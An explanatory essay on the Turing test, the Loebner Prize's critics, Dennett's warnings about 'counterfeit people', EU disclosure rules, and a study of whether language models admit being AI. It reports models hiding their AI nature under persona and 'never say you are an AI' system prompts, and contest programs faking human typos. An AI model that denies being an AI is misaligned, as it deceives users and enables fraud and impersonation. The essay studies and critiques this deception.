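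After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it, and asking the same question several times. The rules forbade both, which excluded the questions most likely to expose a program. Decades later, in Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators who typed nonsense were among the most accurate.

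Programs also imitated the way people type. For most of the contest's history, judges saw each character as it arrived, so they could watch a program make a mistake and fix it. Hayes and Ford reported in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that a winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the organisers also had rules about typing speed so that programs would not give themselves away by typing too fast.

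The organisers dropped the restriction to one topic in 1995, but entrants still looked for characters that would excuse weak answers. The 1997 winner, CONVERSE, instead gave strong opinions about that week's news from the White House. It narrowly beat a program that posed as a stranded teenager asking for help over the internet. Over the years, conversations ranged from five minutes to more than 20.

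The best program each year won a bronze medal and usually a few thousand dollars. Nobody ever won the $25,000 prize for a program that judges could not tell from a person and that convinced them the person was the machine. GPT-4.5, with its persona prompt, would have had a good claim to it. The gold medal and $100,000 required a program that could also handle images and sound.

In the last contest, in 2019, members of the public chatted with 17 programs that they knew to be programs. There were no human competitors, so it was no longer a Turing test. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won for the fifth time.

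### Springs on shoes

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the contest a publicity stunt and offered a mock prize to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

Shieber argued that a technology prize works when it has a clear purpose and the task is just beyond what engineers can already do. His example was the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which the British engineer Henry Kremer set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977. By 1959, engineers understood the science they needed but had little reason to combine it. The Loebner Prize met neither condition, because the full Turing test was far out of reach and the restricted one had no clear purpose.

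Even restricting the topic did not simplify the task. The referees discussed whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was about Washington or about marmosets. Shieber argued that the committee should have limited what the programs had to do, not the subject matter. A natural conversation about wine can turn to any subject, but taking down a spoken request to transfer money is a limited task, and a researcher can measure how well a program does it.

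Shieber explains the effect of an annual deadline by imagining a prize for human-powered flight in 1492. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, which is too soon to invent the aerofoil, so everyone builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress. Shieber is replying to Robert Epstein, who organised the 1991 contest and concluded from it that little had changed since ELIZA.

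Loebner defended the contest as a way to measure the state of the art, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016). Shieber's criticism of the contest seems to have been right. The models that now pass the Turing test came from research on programs that learn to predict text, while the prize-winners mostly refined keyword matching, so anyone who followed the field through the contest would have missed the progress that mattered. This is a stronger objection to a yearly prize for weak programs than to the test itself, which Shieber later defended in his reply to Block.

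Under Campbell's law, a measure becomes less reliable the more people depend on it for decisions. *The flawed Turing test* uses this law to argue more broadly that the first program to pass will probably lack whatever the test is supposed to detect, because its builders will have aimed at the test. The whimsical program is a good example. The recent passes are less clear examples because the models' developers did not train them for the test, though Jones and Bergen did choose the persona prompt for its success on it.

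### Artificial con artists

Hayes and Ford go further than Shieber and reject the goal itself. They conclude that the test calls for "not an artificial intelligence, but an artificial con artist", because to win, a machine has to seem human all the time, watch for anything mechanical in its opponent's replies and hide any talent that people lack.

They explain this with the game between a man and a woman. Suppose women tend to use more colour words than men, as some linguists have found. A woman says "crimson" because that is how she talks. To win, a man has to know that women talk this way and then choose the word deliberately, which is a different skill. The persona prompt gives a machine the same kind of knowledge about 19-year-olds.

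The test is also unequal because a human witness can tell the truth, while the machine has to lie as soon as someone asks where it grew up. Jones and Bergen suggest that Turing may have avoided this by having a man and a machine both pretend to be women, so that both have to lie. In the usual version, a model trained never to deny being an AI will lose whenever a judge asks if it is one, however well it talks, so a low score can be a sign of honesty.

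Hayes and Ford's other main argument is that nobody needs an artificial person, because there are already plenty of people and machines are useful for doing what people can't. Hayes and Ford compare disguising a computer's abilities to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Early inventors reasonably copied birds, the only flying things they could study. But progress came when engineers like the Wright brothers divided flight into problems such as lift and stability and solved each by whatever means worked, without having to make a machine that passed for a bird.

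Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, uses the same analogy and says that AI should make "intellectual tools" instead of intellectual statues. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, also wants computers to interact with people, not imitate them.

The bird analogy is a convincing argument against making imitation the goal, but less so against using it as a method for reaching other goals. Language models start by learning to continue text that people wrote. This is about as close as AI research has come to copying the bird, and it worked far better than writing rules of conversation by hand. But developers then train the models to be helpful, and the result is usually easy to recognise as a machine. GPT-4o without a persona prompt won only 21% of its Turing test games.

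Whitby thought a machine would probably never pass the Turing test, partly because such a machine would have little use, and he doubted that bigger and faster computers alone would bring success. Machines have since passed, largely as a by-product of work on general-purpose models, which were given about a page of instructions for the test. This weakens his forecast but supports his practical advice, since the people who aimed directly at the test for 28 years did not pass it.

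Hayes and Ford were also too pessimistic about measurement. They said that the game can detect only complete success, not partial progress. That is true of a single verdict, but hundreds of games give a win rate, and a win rate of 36% is clearly different from one of 21%.

### What the test is good for

People can defend the Turing test without claiming that every machine should seem human. Jones and Bergen, for example, value it because a model can't memorise its answers in advance. The test also changes as people learn. Hayes and Ford count this as a defect, since a test with a moving boundary has no stable end point. Their objection applies if the test is a goal for AI to reach, but the change is an advantage if the test is used to measure how well people can currently tell machines from humans.

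Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. This is relevant to jobs that consist partly of short exchanges, but the test is only a rough guide to whether a program could do them. A receptionist also has to book the right appointment, and many callers will accept a machine they know is a machine if it does that. Passing the test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to replace a worker.

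Imitating people is a more natural goal for scientists who want to explain how people work. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, defends indistinguishability from people as a scientific criterion. A theory of human conversation ought to be able to produce human conversation, mistakes included, just as a model of the weather ought to produce realistic storms. Harnad would not be satisfied by a program that fooled a stranger for five minutes. Hayes and Ford reject imitation even as a scientific goal, because they expect the general principles of thinking to matter more than the details specific to humans.

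Some practical uses also need human-like behaviour, so Hayes and Ford's remark that a truly human-like program "would be nearly useless" is too strong. A medical student practising history-taking needs a simulated patient that forgets dates, leaves out embarrassing symptoms and answers a different question from the one asked. One that lists its symptoms in tidy paragraphs would teach the student very little. Similarly, if developers test a chatbot on simulated users who always ask clear questions, the chatbot will look better than it is.

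These simulations have to resemble a whole population. GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than real people were when it played a terse 19-year-old, but a hundred copies of that persona would not represent the range of real patients. Hasan and colleagues trained models to act as simulated patients, which raised their human-likeness scores but also made their conversations more alike. Comparing the variety of simulated and real conversations is therefore more useful here than an interrogator's verdict. The simulation also doesn't have to deceive anyone, since medical students have long practised on people they knew were actors.

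### Counterfeit people

Thirty-two years after he headed the first Loebner committee, Dennett wrote an essay in *The Atlantic* calling machines that pass for people "counterfeit people". In the passage reprinted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted making them to be illegal.

Dennett's comparison with money explains why he thought the harm would spread beyond the people a machine deceives. Whoever accepts a forged banknote loses money, but if there are enough forgeries, people also stop trusting genuine notes. Likewise, someone who has met many machines posing as people has reason to doubt strangers who are human. Dennett feared the political effects most. He argued that democracy depends on informed consent, and that counterfeit people would let whoever controls them exploit everyone else's attention and fears. In *Counterfeit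 digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) calls Dennett's essay alarmist.

People have always been able to lie about who they are, but AI mainly makes it cheaper to do on a large scale. A criminal gang that wants to hold 10,000 friendly conversations at once could use one program instead of thousands of people. *Inverse Turing Bench* lists fraud, misinformation and fake public support among the harms. The money analogy also suggests a limit to Dennett's proposal, because play money is not counterfeit. Similarly, a simulated patient in a classroom is an imitation that nobody passes off as real, but a ban on making imitations would cover it too.

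Jones and Bergen call the test a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people about what it is, so on this view a pass is a warning. Winning 49 of 108 games is not enough to show that a machine really matches people, which anyone claiming a pass as an achievement has to do. But someone worried about fraud should want strong evidence that people can spot the machine, and this result is nowhere near that. Even a machine that wins only a third of its games is alarming, because victims of fraud have no real person to compare it with and no reason to suspect anything.

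### A duty to tell people

In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), the computer scientist Philip Wadler called Dennett's proposal sensible and asked whether anyone was campaigning for such a law. The European Union was already working on a milder law. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, but does not ban human-like machines.

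The provider, meaning the company or other body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, must design a chatbot, voice assistant or similar system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of their first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that this duty is meant to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud, among other risks. The guidelines are not binding. Fines for breaching the duty can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

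EU lawmakers postponed much of the rest of the AI Act in June 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains that the delay applies mostly to rules for high-risk systems and doesn't affect this duty. Systems already on the market had a short extension, until 2 December 2026, to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

A provider doesn't have to tell people that they are talking to AI if this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that the exception is narrow, and that the AI's nature must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, interrogators knew that one of two witnesses was a machine and still could not tell which, so a provider can hardly argue that a model's conversation alone makes its nature obvious. The setting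 might, for example on a website that people visit to use a chatbot.

### Asking the machine

On-screen notices that a chatbot is an AI are easy to remove and can't be shown on a phone call. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that models admit to being an AI whenever someone sincerely asks. It distinguishes what a system is from the role it plays. A companion program may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but must answer no to "Are you a human?"

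To find out how models behave now, the researchers asked six models 20 versions of the question in text, varying the system prompt and repeating each combination ten times. Only a clear statement that it was an AI counted as disclosure, so "that's kinda deep for me" counted as a failure.

| System prompt | How often the models disclosed that they were AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Nearly always, for most models |
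| Be a 20-year-old called Jane | Less than half the time, for most models |
| Be Jane and never break character | Less often still |
| Be Jane and never say you are an AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

The second row is arguably the most worrying, because nobody had told the models to hide anything. A company that gives its customer service program a name and an age may unintentionally get one that claims to be human. Gausen and colleagues also tried starting the prompts with an instruction to always disclose being an AI. When a prompt also included an instruction never to disclose this, disclosure rose only to somewhere below 25%.

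The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old, and newer ones may behave better. The test consisted of one question and one answer in English. In a longer conversation, a user could insist, or the model could settle further into its role.

Even perfectly reliable disclosure would protect only people who ask. Interrogators asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Suppose that GPT-4.5 had admitted the truth and lost all of those games, and had kept its 73% win rate in the rest. It would still have won

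0.81 × 73% = 59%

of its games overall, and those interrogators had come specifically to find a machine. Unsuspecting people would presumably ask much less often. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that disclosure would still force a fraudster to risk the question or spend effort on removing the behaviour. Notice at the start protects people who don't think to ask, as long as the company obeys the law. Neither measure does much against a determined criminal with an open model, so Dennett's worry remains.

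### Which uses need an imitation

The uses of conversational AI differ in whom the machine has to resemble and in whether anyone has to be deceived.

| Use | Does the other person know it is a machine? | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service or tutoring | Yes | Correct, clear and polite answers |
| Companionship | Yes | Warmth, memory and a steady personality |
| Practice patient or customer | Yes | The behaviour of real patients or customers, in all its variety |
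| Simulated user for testing software | Nobody needs to be deceived | The requests and mistakes of real users |
| Experiments on spotting machines | Only that some witnesses are machines | To match the judge's idea of a person |
| Fraud or fake public support | No | To match the victim's idea of a person |

Only the last two uses need a machine that people mistake for a human. Customer service and tutoring need pleasant and competent conversation, which a developer can measure by asking users, who know they are talking to a machine, whether they got the help they wanted. These users may not like a program more for seeming human. In the collections of chatbot answers that Cheng and colleagues studied, people slightly preferred the ones with a less human tone.

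Companion chatbots are the hardest case. Gausen and colleagues point out that people who use them want something close to human interaction, and that frequent reminders that they are talking to an AI would spoil it. Emotional responsiveness and a consistent personality make a chatbot a good companion, but they would also help it deceive people into thinking it is human. Users can still enjoy an immersive conversation without believing they are talking to a person, much as readers care about characters in novels. EU law requires disclosure for companions as it does for other chatbots. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's guidelines include AI companions, and even robotic pets, among the systems whose makers must tell people that they are dealing with AI.
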